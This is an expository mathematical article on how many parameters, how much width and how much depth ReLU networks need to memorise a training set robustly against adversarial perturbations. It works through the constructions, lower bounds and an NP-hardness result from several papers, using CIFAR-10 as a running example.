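# Robust memorisation in neural networks and its cost in parameters and samples

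## What it means to memorise a training set robustly

A neural network memorises a training set when it gives the right label to every example in the set. It memorises the set robustly when it also gives each example's label to every input within a fixed distance of that example. Researchers have studied plain memorisation since the 1980s, mainly to learn how large a network must be to fit any N labelled examples. They became interested in robust memorisation later, with the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, and that a network then misclassifies.

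A network that fits its training set robustly may still not be robust on new inputs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, note that existing training methods can bring the error under attack close to zero on the training data while it stays high on new data. The theory therefore has to account for both the number of parameters needed to fit the training set robustly and the number of samples needed for robustness on new data.

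The running example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with N = 50,000 training images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in d = 3,072 dimensions, with every coordinate between 0 and 1.

### Networks and their size

A ReLU network alternates two operations. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix W and adds a vector b. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative entry by zero. For a network of L layers and an input x, the computation runs

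a₀ = x, a_ℓ = max{0, W_ℓ a_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ} for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1, and f(x) = W_L a_{L−1} + b_L.

The depth is L, and the width is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. The output f(x) is a single number. With two classes, the labels are usually −1 and +1, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. With C classes, the labels are 1 to C, and the predicted class is the integer nearest to f(x).

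Researchers count parameters in two ways. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count every entry of every weight matrix W and bias vector b, including zeros, as practitioners do. By this count, a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on CIFAR-10 has 3,073 × 100 + 101 = 307,401 parameters. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, count only the nonzero entries, as do Li and colleagues. The choice can change a result by a large factor. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, with one nonzero weight each, has a million weights by the first count and 1,000 by the second.

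### Perturbations, balls and errors

A training set consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), where x_i is an input and y_i its label. A network f memorises the set, or interpolates it, if f(x_i) = y_i for every i. A class of networks that can memorise any dataset of size N can fit even random labels.

An adversarial perturbation moves x_i to a nearby point x′ chosen to change the network's answer. Most papers measure this distance in one of two ways. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single entry. The points within distance μ of x_i form a ball around x_i, which is round for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ∞.

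In high dimension, an ℓ∞ ball is much larger than an ℓ2 ball of the same radius. The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker shift each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Shifting every value by the full 8 steps moves the image by √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 in ℓ2 distance. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 8/255, a change spread evenly over the image could alter each value by only about a seventh of one step.

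A network f robustly memorises the dataset at radius μ if f(x′) = y_i for every i and every x′ in the ball of radius μ around x_i. Kim and colleagues require this exact output, while Yu and colleagues require only that y_i be the label nearest to f(x′).

Li and colleagues formally define two error rates that go with robust memorisation. The robust training error is the share of training points whose ball contains at least one misclassified input. A network robustly memorises the training set when this error is zero. The robust test error is the probability that the ball around a new point, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, contains a misclassified input. The robust generalisation gap is the robust test error minus the robust training error. A single misclassified input makes the whole ball count as an error, so both rates are at least as high as the ordinary error rates.

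### Separation and the robustness ratio

No classifier can be robust at a radius so large that balls with different labels overlap. The separation of a dataset is the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. Let ε be half of it. The robustness ratio is

ρ = μ / ε,

the robustness radius divided by half the separation. Only this ratio matters, as Kim and colleagues point out. If every training point moves c times as far from the origin, ε and μ both grow by the factor c, and the old network fits the new data once its first weight matrix shrinks by the same factor. The number of parameters stays the same.

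To see why ρ cannot exceed 1, let x and z be the two closest training points with different labels. They are 2ε apart, so their midpoint m is at distance ε from each. If μ is larger than ε, the balls of radius μ around x and z both contain m. A robust memoriser would then have to output both labels at m, which is impossible because a function has only one value at each point.

The case ρ = 1 needs a little more care. Take the balls without their boundaries. They now touch at m but share no point, so a function with a jump at m could still satisfy the definition. A continuous function cannot. Along the straight line from x towards m the output equals the label of x at every step, and continuity forces f(m) to have the same value. The same walk from z gives f(m) the label of z. ReLU networks are continuous, because affine maps and the ReLU are, so they can memorise robustly only for ρ below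 1. If the balls include their boundaries, m belongs to both and even a function with jumps fails at ρ = 1. (There is one harmless exception. If the balls have no boundary and only the sign of f counts, a continuous f can pass through zero exactly at m.)

Kim and colleagues and Yu and colleagues measure separation differently from each other, and *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) uses a third convention. The table converts each to ρ.

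| Work | Separation symbol | Meaning | Radius | Balls | Feasible radii | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ε_D | half the smallest ℓ2 distance | μ | ℓ2, open | μ < ε_D | μ/ε_D |
| Yu and colleagues | λ_D | full smallest ℓ∞ distance | μ | ℓ∞, closed | μ < λ_D/2 | 2μ/λ_D |
| Egosi and colleagues | δ | full smallest ℓ2 distance | σ | ℓ2, closed | σ < δ/2 | 2σ/δ |
| Li and colleagues | 2ε | full distance, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | δ | same norm, closed | δ < ε | δ/ε |

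A ratio σ/δ of 0.15 in Egosi and colleagues is thus equivalent to ρ = 0.30 in Kim and colleagues. The letter δ stands for a separation in one paper and a radius in another. Egosi and colleagues also consider ℓ∞ balls but still measure separation in ℓ2. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius σ are at ℓ2 distance σ√d from its centre, so a robust fit to every dataset with separation δ is possible only for σ below δ/(2√d), which is about δ/111 for d = 3,072.

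### How far apart real classes are

Whether ρ is below 1 for real data is an empirical question. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation between classes in four image datasets. For every training image, they used exact search to find the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class, then took the minimum over the whole set. They repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels. The values of ρ below are half their distances.

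| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Smallest distance, true labels | ρ | Smallest distance, random labels | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 | 0.231 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 5.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.06 | 0.000 | no robust fit possible |

For CIFAR-10, half the separation is 0.106 and the radius is 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, which gives ρ ≈ 0.30, so the balls that experimenters use are far from overlapping.

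Plain memorisation requires only that no input appear twice with different labels, but robust memorisation also depends on how far apart inputs with different labels are. Random relabelling puts different labels on near neighbours. The columns for random labels show this on SVHN, where relabelling pushes ρ far above 1, and on Restricted ImageNet, where it gives duplicate images different labels.

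Yang and colleagues left out a few images when calculating the figures for true labels. In SVHN, they left out three of 73,257: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet needed a similar clean-up. Images outside a finite sample may also be closer together than the minimum distance within it, although no CIFAR-10 test image was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. To check feasibility, Yang and colleagues trained a standard network with access to the CIFAR-10 test images and reached 99.99% accuracy under attack at radius 0.031. An attack can miss inputs that the network gets wrong, so the true robust accuracy may be lower, but the result suggests that a network of ordinary design can fit such data robustly once it has seen them.

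All these distances are ℓ∞ distances. The ℓ2 distance between two points is never smaller than their ℓ∞ distance, so the ℓ2 separation of CIFAR-10 is at least 0.212 and may be much larger. For theorems about ℓ2 balls, the running example keeps the same N and d, with ρ = 0.30 as an illustrative value.

### Lipschitz constants and smooth interpolation

A simple way to guarantee robustness is to limit how fast the output can change with the input. The maximum rate is the Lipschitz constant of f, the smallest L such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is the norm that measures perturbations.

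Suppose f fits labels of ±1 exactly and has Lipschitz constant L. If x′ is less than 1/L from a training point x_i, then f(x′) differs from y_i by less than 1 and so has the same sign as y_i. Therefore f is robust to radius 1/L.

The separation limits what this argument can deliver. Between the closest pair with different labels the output must change by 2 over a distance of 2ε, so L is at least 1/ε and the guaranteed radius is at most ε. Yang and colleagues give a function that attains the limit,

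f(x) = (dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺)) / (2ε),

where X⁺ and X⁻ are the sets of points with positive and negative labels. Each distance changes by at most the length of a step in x, so their difference changes by at most twice that length, and L is at most 1/ε. At a positive training point the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2ε, so f is at least 1 there; negative points are the mirror image. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, say animals against vehicles, such a function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/0.106 ≈ 9.4 in the ℓ∞ norm. Robustness at 8/255 would already follow from a constant of 255/8 ≈ 32. The function exists on paper, however, and how many parameters a network needs in order to compute something like it is a separate matter.

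A small Lipschitz constant is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. If f equals +1 or −1 on whole balls of radius ρε, the closest two balls with opposite labels are 2ε(1 − ρ) apart, and f must change by 2 between them. The Lipschitz constant is then at least 1/(ε(1 − ρ)), which is 100/ε at ρ = 0.99. The network is still robust because the steep part of f lies between the balls.

Robust memorisation differs from smooth interpolation, which some papers call "robust interpolation". Smooth interpolation means fitting training data, often with noisy numerical labels, by a function f with a small Lipschitz constant. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke used this setting for their "law of robustness" in 2021. There, label noise makes a smooth fit hard, and robustness is measured by the maximum steepness of f over its whole domain. In robust memorisation, the labels are classes, the data have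 a known separation, and only the answers inside the balls around the training points count. A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant therefore does not automatically rule out a robust memoriser of the same size. Li and colleagues also stress that a Lipschitz constant together with a training error is not the same as robust test error.

### What memorisation costs without robustness

Every robust memoriser is a memoriser, so robust memorisation needs at least as many parameters as plain memorisation. The standard lower bound comes from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning one of two labels to each point, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved in 1995 that ReLU networks with P parameters have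 a VC dimension of at most cP² for some constant c.

If networks with P parameters can memorise every dataset of N points, they can produce all 2^N labellings of any N distinct points, and so shatter them. Their VC dimension is therefore at least N. Since it is also at most cP², we get P ≥ √(N/c), so memorising N points takes at least on the order of √N parameters. The argument also holds if the networks only have to memorise datasets above a certain separation, because they still shatter any N points spaced that far apart.

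In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) bounded the VC dimension of networks with W parameters and L layers by a multiple of W·L·log W. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore needs on the order of N/log N parameters, and only a network whose depth grows with N can come near √N.

It took three decades to find constructions that reach that floor. In 1988 Eric Baum showed that one hidden layer of ⌈N/d⌉ threshold neurons, which output 0 or 1, can fit any two-class labelling of N points in general position. The parameter count is still of order N. For N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the 17 neurons have about 52,000 weights. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) reduced the number of hidden neurons to about √N with a three-layer ReLU network, but the number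 of parameters was still proportional to N. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) was the first to get below N, with about N^(2/3) parameters and a width of 3. The result requires that the ratio between the largest and the smallest distance in the data is not extreme, because Eduardo Sontag had proved in 1997 that some sets of N points require a number of parameters proportional to N. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) then reached √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, with a deep network of width 12.

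For the running example, √N is about 224 and N^(2/3) about 1,360. Both are smaller than d = 3,072, and a network that uses every input value needs at least one weight for each. Vardi and colleagues give a full count of order d + √N, so on CIFAR-10 the input layer would contain most of the parameters.

Egosi and colleagues describe such constructions as "often quite delicate", and the network of Vardi and colleagues shows why. Its first layers project all training points onto a line and stretch the line until any two points lie at least 2 apart, so that each point's position serves as its code. Later layers store the codes and labels of many points in the binary digits of a few very long weights. They extract these one by one and output a stored label when the input's code lies within 1 of the stored code. The weights must be long because the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes can carry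 about 166,000 bits of information, while 224 weights (about √50,000) of 32 bits each hold about 7,200. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network that memorises N points with about √N parameters needs weights of about √N bits.

The projection ruins robustness to changes in the input. Projecting N points from d dimensions onto a line can bring some pairs closer together by a factor of about N²√d. To restore the gaps, the network multiplies the projected value by 2N²√(πd)/δ, where δ is the smallest distance between any two training points. For CIFAR-10 this factor is about 4.9 × 10¹¹/δ. A step of 10⁻¹¹ δ along the direction of projection therefore moves the code by almost 5, out of the window around the stored code and possibly into that of another image. The construction doesn't guarantee the right label there. The factor N² covers the worst case, and a smaller one might be enough for some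 datasets, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A robust network has to separate whole balls around the training points, and the projection only separates the points themselves.

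## A network that memorises any separated dataset at any feasible radius

A network can separate whole balls by comparing the input with every training point. Li and colleagues built such a network in 2022 for radii below a quarter of the full separation. In 2024, Yu and colleagues built one that works at every radius for which a continuous function can separate the balls. Below, λ is the full distance between the closest two training points with different labels and μ is the robustness radius, so ρ = 2μ/λ.

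### One bump per training point

The construction of Li and colleagues handles two classes, with all training points in a ball of radius 1 around the origin. For each positive training point x_i, a small network computes a bump ψ_i. The bump is above 3/4 within distance μ of x_i and below 1/(2N) beyond some larger distance R. The classifier adds up the bumps of all positive points:

f(x) = 4 · Σ ψ_i(x) − 5/2.

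Inside the ball of a positive point, that point's bump contributes more than 3 to f, so f is above 1/2. Every input in the ball of a negative point is at least λ − μ from every positive point, so if R is no larger than λ − μ, all the bumps are low there. Even N of them together contribute less than 4 · N · 1/(2N) = 2, so f is below −1/2.

For ℓ2 balls, each bump takes three steps. The network first approximates the squared distance s from the input to x_i. It then raises s to a power m and multiplies the result by a constant K, chosen so that K·s^m is at most 1/4 inside the small ball and at least 4N beyond R. Finally, it approximates 1/(1 + K·s^m), which is at least 4/5 inside the small ball and less than 1/(4N) beyond R. The power m must be large enough that K·s^m grows by a factor of at least 16N between the two radii, which is 800,000 for the running example. At μ = λ/4, where R can be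 3μ, s grows by a factor of 9, so m = 7 is enough if we ignore approximation errors. For ℓ∞ balls, a ReLU network can compute the distance exactly, and the other steps stay the same.

The theorem requires μ < λ/4, or equivalently ρ < 1/2. CIFAR-10 at the usual radius meets this condition, with ρ ≈ 0.30. As μ approaches λ/2, the gap between the distances μ and λ − μ shrinks to zero, and a bump must fall from high to low within that gap.

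The number of parameters is of order Nd·log(d/μ) plus N times a power of log(N/μ). This is usually summarised as "Nd up to logarithms", but the logarithmic factors can be large. The proof bounds the second term by N·log⁷(N/μ), and for CIFAR-10 at μ = 8/255 the seventh power of the natural logarithm is about 120 million, compared with d = 3,072. The bound leaves the constants open, so it doesn't give an actual network size. The network is also very wide, with width of order Nd, because the bumps sit side by side.

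### One function per point, and a running maximum

Yu and colleagues replace the sum of bumps with a maximum, which removes both the logarithms and the limit on the radius. Their network handles any number of classes L, with labels 1 to L, and ℓ∞ balls. Let x[j] be the j-th coordinate of the input. For each training point x_i with label y_i, define

E_i(x) = y_i − (y_i / (λ − 2μ)) · Σ_j max{0, |x[j] − x_i[j]| − μ}.

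Each term of the sum measures how far coordinate j of the input lies outside the ball around x_i. Inside the ball every term is zero, so E_i(x) = y_i. Outside it at least one term is positive, so E_i(x) < y_i.

Now take an input x in the ball around another point x_k with a different label. The points x_i and x_k differ by at least λ in some coordinate, and x differs from x_k by at most μ in that coordinate. So x differs from x_i by at least λ − μ there, and the corresponding term of the sum is at least λ − 2μ. Multiplied by y_i/(λ − 2μ), this term alone is at least y_i, so E_i(x) is at most 0.

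The network's output is the largest of these values,

F(x) = max{0, E₁(x), …, E_N(x)}.

In the ball around x_k, the function E_k equals y_k, the functions for other points with the same label are at most y_k, and all the rest are at most 0. The maximum is therefore y_k. This holds whenever λ − 2μ > 0, which is the condition ρ < 1.

A ReLU network can compute this maximum one training point at a time, because max{u, v} = u + max{0, v − u}. It uses two hidden layers per point. The first holds three things:

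- the running maximum M over the points so far (one neuron);
- how far each coordinate of the input lies below or above the ball around x_i (2d neurons);
- a copy of the input (d neurons).

The second layer holds M, the possible increase max{0, E_i(x) − M}, and the copy of the input. The next layer adds the increase to M and starts on the next training point.

A ReLU would turn any negative coordinate in the copy into zero, so the first layer adds a constant T to every coordinate, large enough that x[j] + T is positive for every input in any of the balls. The ReLU then leaves these values unchanged, and the biases in later layers account for the shift.

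### Three points on a line

Take training points at 0, 1 and 3 with labels 2, 1 and 2. (The theorem assumes more than nine dimensions, but the construction works in one.) The closest points with different labels are 0 and 1, so λ = 1. Let μ = 0.4, which gives ρ = 0.8 and λ − 2μ = 0.2. The three functions are

E₁(x) = 2 − 10 · max{0, |x| − 0.4},
E₂(x) = 1 − 5 · max{0, |x − 1| − 0.4},
E₃(x) = 2 − 10 · max{0, |x − 3| − 0.4}.

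| Input | Position | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | edge of the ball around 0 | 2 | 0 | −20 | 2 |
| 0.7 | in the ball around 1 | −1 | 1 | −17 | 1 |
| 3.3 | in the ball around 3 | −27 | −8.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | between two balls | 1 | 0.5 | −19 | 1 |
| 2 | between two balls | −14 | −2 | −4 | 0 |

The first three outputs are the required labels. The last two inputs lie in no ball, and the theorem allows any output there.

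Suppose the input is 0.7 and T = 4, so the network carries the value 4.7. M starts at 0. The first hidden layer computes that the input lies 0.3 above the ball around 0, and the second computes an increase of max{0, 2 − 10 · 0.3 − 0} = 0, so M stays at 0. In the third layer, both comparisons with the ball around 1 give zero because the input is inside it, so the fourth computes an increase of max{0, 1 − 0} = 1, which raises M to 1. The fifth computes that the input lies 1.9 below the ball around 3, and the sixth computes an increase of max{0, 2 − 10 · 1.9 − 1} = 0. The output layer adds 1 and 0 and returns the label 1. The network has seven layers and at most four neurons in each.

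### The size for CIFAR-10

The network has width 3d + 1 and depth 2N + 1. Yu and colleagues count (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero parameters. For CIFAR-10, the width is 9,217, the depth is 100,001, and the number of nonzero parameters is 1,843,413,133.

This count looks somewhat too high. The proof counts 8d parameters for the 2d neurons that compare the input with a ball, but each has only one weight and one bias, which makes 4d. With that correction the total is about 1.23 billion. Either way it is proportional to Nd, the number of colour values in the training set (about 154 million for CIFAR-10), because the biases contain every colour value of every training image. The network is a list of the training images with a rule for comparing them with the input, and anyone with the data can write down its weights in polynomial time.

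Kim and colleagues put the size of the network at order Nd², counting zero weights. It is an open problem whether a much smaller network could do the same, since the lower bound Yu and colleagues cite is only of order √(Nd).

This network outputs exactly y_i on the whole ball around x_i, which is more than Yu and colleagues require. A network that meets only their weaker requirement can be made exact by adding a staircase function that rounds its output to the nearest label. This takes at most 6L more parameters, or 60 for ten classes.

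The same design works for other norms. For ℓ1 balls, the size is still of order Nd. For ℓ2 balls, the network has to approximate squares, which reintroduces a logarithmic factor. At half the largest feasible radius, the size is then of order Nd·log(d/λ).

### Weights near the largest feasible radius

The number of parameters does not depend on μ, but the size of the weights does. The factor y_i/(λ − 2μ) can be as large as L/(λ(1 − ρ)). For CIFAR-10, with ten classes and λ = 0.212, the factor is at most 67 at the usual radius, about 4,700 at ρ = 0.99 and about 47,000 at ρ = 0.999. It grows without bound as ρ approaches 1, so no single network in the family covers all feasible radii.

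The function is also very steep between the balls. Its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm can reach d times the largest factor, because a small step in every coordinate changes all d terms of the sum. For CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, that product is about 206,000. The steepness does not affect points inside the balls, where the output is constant.

For two classes with labels ±1, Yu and colleagues give a second construction that avoids both effects. Let x_w be the training point nearest to the input in ℓ∞ distance. The output is

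f(x) = y_w · max{0, 1 − (2/λ) · ‖x − x_w‖∞}.

The graph of f has a pyramid over each training point. Its height is +1 or −1 at the point and reaches 0 at distance λ/2. Pyramids with opposite signs don't overlap, because their centres are at least λ apart. So f has the correct sign everywhere within distance λ/2 of each training point, and the same network is robust at every μ below λ/2. The Lipschitz constant of f is 2/λ, the smallest possible.

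The weights are now of order 1/λ plus the largest coordinate in the data, regardless of the radius. In exchange, the output is small near the edges of the balls. At distance μ from a training point, its absolute value can be as small as 1 − ρ, which is 0.70 for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius but 0.01 at ρ = 0.99. The network still satisfies the definition, which depends only on the output's sign, but a small output leaves little room for rounding errors.

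The network again goes through the training points one by one. It stores the value of the highest pyramid so far at the input and replaces it when the next one is higher there. Most of the layers are used to compute the ℓ∞ distance to each point, which is a maximum over d coordinates. The network compares the coordinates in pairs, keeps the larger value from each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. With d = 3,072 this takes 12 rounds of two layers. The comparisons need a number of parameters proportional to d, but the network must also copy the whole input through all of its layers, which raises the total to order Nd log d. For CIFAR-10 the network has 1,450,001 hidden layers. Yu and colleagues describe an extension to more than two classes as a challenging problem.

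### How narrow and how shallow a network can be

The width of 3d + 1 is close to the minimum for a network that must memorise every dataset at every feasible radius. Yu and colleagues prove that no network of width below d can do this when N is at least d + 1. Their proof uses a small dataset in which the origin has one label and the d unit vectors, each with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, have another. The dataset's separation is λ = 1.

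If the first hidden layer has fewer than d neurons, its weight matrix maps some nonzero vector v to zero, so moving the input along v does not change the network's output. We can scale v so that its largest entry in absolute value, say the s-th, equals 1. We then move the origin by 1/3 in coordinate s. In every other coordinate, we move the origin and the s-th unit vector by at most 1/3 in opposite directions, choosing the moves so that the two new points differ by exactly (2/3)·v. The network gives the same output at both points, so it is wrong in at least one of the two balls of radius 0.4.

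Kim and colleagues strengthen this result by showing that, for every ρ above 1/2, some dataset requires a width of at least min(N − 1, d), whether or not N exceeds d. The example above shows where the 1/2 comes from. If the two points each move towards the other by μ in coordinate s, they still differ by 1 − 2μ there. They may have to differ by as much in the other coordinates, where moves of size μ can produce a difference of at most 2μ. The construction therefore works when 1 − 2μ ≤ 2μ, or μ ≥ 1/4, which for λ = 1 means ρ ≥ 1/2.

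Below that ratio, networks narrower than d can be enough for datasets of moderate size. But Yu and colleagues show that width d remains necessary at any ratio if the dataset can be arbitrarily large. They surround one point with so many points of another label that the balls around those points fill a closed shell. A narrow network's output is constant along some line through the central point, and that line crosses the shell. At ρ = 0.30 in 3,072 dimensions, filling the shell takes more than 10^2,700 points, so this result does not apply to real training sets.

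Even the result for large radii concerns the worst dataset, and it guarantees failure on only a small fraction of the points. For a dataset made of shifted copies of the origin and the unit vectors, Yu and colleagues prove that a narrow network fails on at least one in every d + 1 points. At CIFAR-10's input dimension, that is about 16 points out of 50,000.

Depth matters too, though less sharply. A network with one hidden layer (depth 2) can memorise any separated dataset at any feasible radius if it is wide enough, because such networks can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region. N hidden neurons are enough for memorisation without robustness but not for robust memorisation, as Yu and colleagues show with N points at the positions 1, 2, …, N on a line. From the fourth point on, the labels alternate between 2 and 4, and the radius is 0.4. Neighbouring balls are 0.2 apart.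 Across this gap the output must change by at least 1, from within 0.5 of one label to within 0.5 of the other, so its slope must reach 5 somewhere in the gap. Inside the balls the average slope is at most 2.5, because the output has to stay near one label. The graph must therefore bend at least twice between each pair of neighbours. On a line, each neuron in a one-layer network can bend the graph at only one place, so the network needs at least 2(N − 4) neurons. For N = 50,000 that is 99,992, about twice as many as are enough without robustness.

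No such network, at any width, can represent the function with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. On the dataset of the origin and the unit vectors, a Lipschitz constant of 2 forces the output to equal 1 − 2‖x‖∞ throughout a cube next to the origin. In this cube, ‖x‖∞ is the largest coordinate, which bends only where two coordinates tie for the maximum. A neuron in a one-layer network bends the function along an entire hyperplane, including places where the function should be linear.

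### Finding a small robust network is NP-hard

So far the networks have been as large as the construction required, but in practice people choose the network first and then look for weights. Yu and colleagues prove that this search can be hard even for a tiny network. It is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer of two neurons can robustly memorise a given dataset at a given radius. No algorithm can decide every such case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

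The proof translates a logic problem, reversible 6-SAT, into a dataset. Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether k true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list is true. A clause is true when at least one of its six literals (variables or their negations) is true. In a reversible formula, flipping all the variables at once never changes whether the formula is true, so in any solution every clause contains at least one true literal and at least one false one.

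The dataset has one dimension per variable. Each axis has points with label 1 at distance k from the origin, in both directions, and points with label 2 at distance 2k. Each clause adds a point with label 1. Its coordinates are k/4 for variables that appear unnegated in the clause, −k/4 for variables that appear negated, and 0 for the rest. The radius is slightly less than 1/2.

Suppose a solution exists, written as a vector v with entries +1 for true and −1 for false. Two neurons can compute whether |v · x| exceeds 1.5k, and the network assigns label 2 if it does and label 1 otherwise. The points on the axes have |v · x| equal to k or 2k. A perturbation within the radius changes v · x by less than k/2, so these points stay on the correct side of the threshold. For a clause point with T true literals and F false ones, v · x is (k/4)(T − F). With five true and one false this is k, which is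 safe. With six true it is 1.5k, and a small perturbation can push it over the threshold. The network is therefore robust on the clause points exactly when every clause has both a true and a false literal.

The longer half of the proof shows the converse. If any two-neuron network memorises this dataset robustly, the signs of its first neuron's weights form a solution to the formula. A fast method for finding such networks would therefore also solve reversible 6-SAT quickly.

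The problem is hard because the network is restricted to two neurons, which means 6,149 parameters on CIFAR-10 inputs. The balls are far from touching, since the dataset's separation is k and ρ is only about 1/k. If the network may grow with the data, the running-maximum construction solves every feasible case in polynomial time. Neither result covers the sizes in between, and Yu and colleagues call extending the hardness proof to general networks very challenging. The known hardness results for plain memorisation also concern small networks, and they don't carry over to robust memorisation or follow from it. NP-hardness concerns the worst dataset, and the near-perfect robust fit that Yang and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 suggests that real images can be easier.

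## How wide a network must be for a given radius

The networks of Yu and colleagues are wide because every layer carries a copy of the input. A narrower network has to discard part of the input in its first layer, and how much it can discard depends on the radius. Egosi and colleagues fix the width k, allow any depth, and ask at which radii σ networks of that width can robustly memorise every dataset of N points. Their δ is the full ℓ2 separation, so ρ = 2σ/δ. The balls below are ℓ2 balls unless the text says otherwise.

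### The bounds on width

Width d + 6 is enough for every feasible radius (every σ below δ/2). The network goes through the training points one by one, as in the running-maximum construction, and also goes through the coordinates one by one. In each layer, d neurons carry the input, four process the current coordinate, one adds up the squared differences so far, and one holds the running maximum. For CIFAR-10, the width is 3,078. The depth is of order Nd·log(d/(1 − ρ)), which for CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.30 is about 1.9 billion layers times an unknown constant.

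For widths from 7 to d + 5, a network can robustly memorise every dataset if

σ/δ ≤ N^(−2/(k−6)) / (8√(ed)),

where e is 2.718…. In the other direction, for every width k below d, some dataset defeats all networks of that width, however deep, if

σ/δ > 2416 · N^(−2/k).

Solving the two inequalities for k gives the result in the paper's title. A width of at least

6 + 2 ln N / ln(δ/(8√(ed)·σ))

is sufficient, and a width below 2 ln N / ln(2416·δ/σ) is not. If σ/δ and d stay fixed while N grows, both expressions are proportional to ln N. So for a radius that does not depend on N, and as long as the width is below d, logarithmic width is both necessary and sufficient. A network of constant width, such as the width-12 network of Vardi and colleagues, can guarantee only a radius that shrinks as a power of N.

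The radius in this corollary still depends on d. The sufficient width is defined only when σ/δ is below 1/(8√(ed)), because otherwise the logarithm in the denominator is zero or negative. For d = 3,072, this limit is 0.00137, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.0027. The proof gives a slightly better bound than the theorem, with an extra factor of √(k − 6) on the right-hand side that removes the dependence on d when k is a fixed fraction of d.

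### Projecting points and projecting balls

Two inputs get the same output whenever the first weight matrix maps them to the same vector, a fact also used in the proof that some datasets require width d. A network of width k < d therefore needs a first weight matrix that keeps balls with different labels apart when it maps them from d dimensions to k.

For single points, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 provides such a map. Given N points in d dimensions and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into k dimensions, with k of order ln N/ε², that changes every squared distance between two points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves this by projecting the points onto a random k-dimensional subspace and multiplying the result by √(d/k). By symmetry, projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random subspace is equivalent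 to keeping the first k coordinates of a random unit vector. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so the squares of the first k add up to k/d on average. When k is large enough, this sum is far from its average so rarely that the failure probabilities for all pairs of points add up to less than 1, so some subspace must work for every pair at once.

The lemma does not guarantee that the balls around differently labelled training points stay disjoint after mapping. Egosi and colleagues give a counterexample. In three dimensions with σ = 0.1, the training points are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), with different labels. The map that sends (a, b, c) to (a − 10b, c) preserves the distance between them exactly. But it also sends (0, −0.1, 0), which lies in the first ball, to (1, 0), the image of the second training point.

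An orthogonal projection without the rescaling maps a ball of radius σ onto a ball of the same radius, but it moves the centres closer together, typically to √(k/d) times their original distance. This factor is about 0.085 for a projection from 3,072 dimensions to 22, so the projected balls stay apart only if σ is small.

### The robust version of the lemma

Take two training points x and x′ with different labels, and let v be the unit vector in the direction of x − x′. If a is in the ball around x and a′ is in the ball around x′, then a − a′ differs from x − x′ by at most 2σ, and x − x′ has length at least δ. The direction of a − a′ is therefore within an angle φ of v, where sin φ = 2σ/δ. Each such pair of balls thus gives a narrow cone of directions around v, instead of the single direction v for a pair of points, and the projection must not send any direction in these cones, of which there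 are at most N², to zero.

Let P be the projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace. If P shortens some unit vector in the cone to length ε or less, it shortens v to at most ε + sin φ. It is therefore enough to control v. The probability that P shortens v to r√(k/d) or less is below e^(k/2)·r^k. Now set

ε = ½ · √(k/(ed)) · N^(−2/k)

and suppose that sin φ is at most ε. Then ε + sin φ is at most √(k/d)·N^(−2/k)/√e, so we can take r = N^(−2/k)/√e, and the probability is below e^(k/2) · e^(−k/2) · N^(−2) = 1/N². Over at most N² cones, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so some projection keeps all the balls apart.

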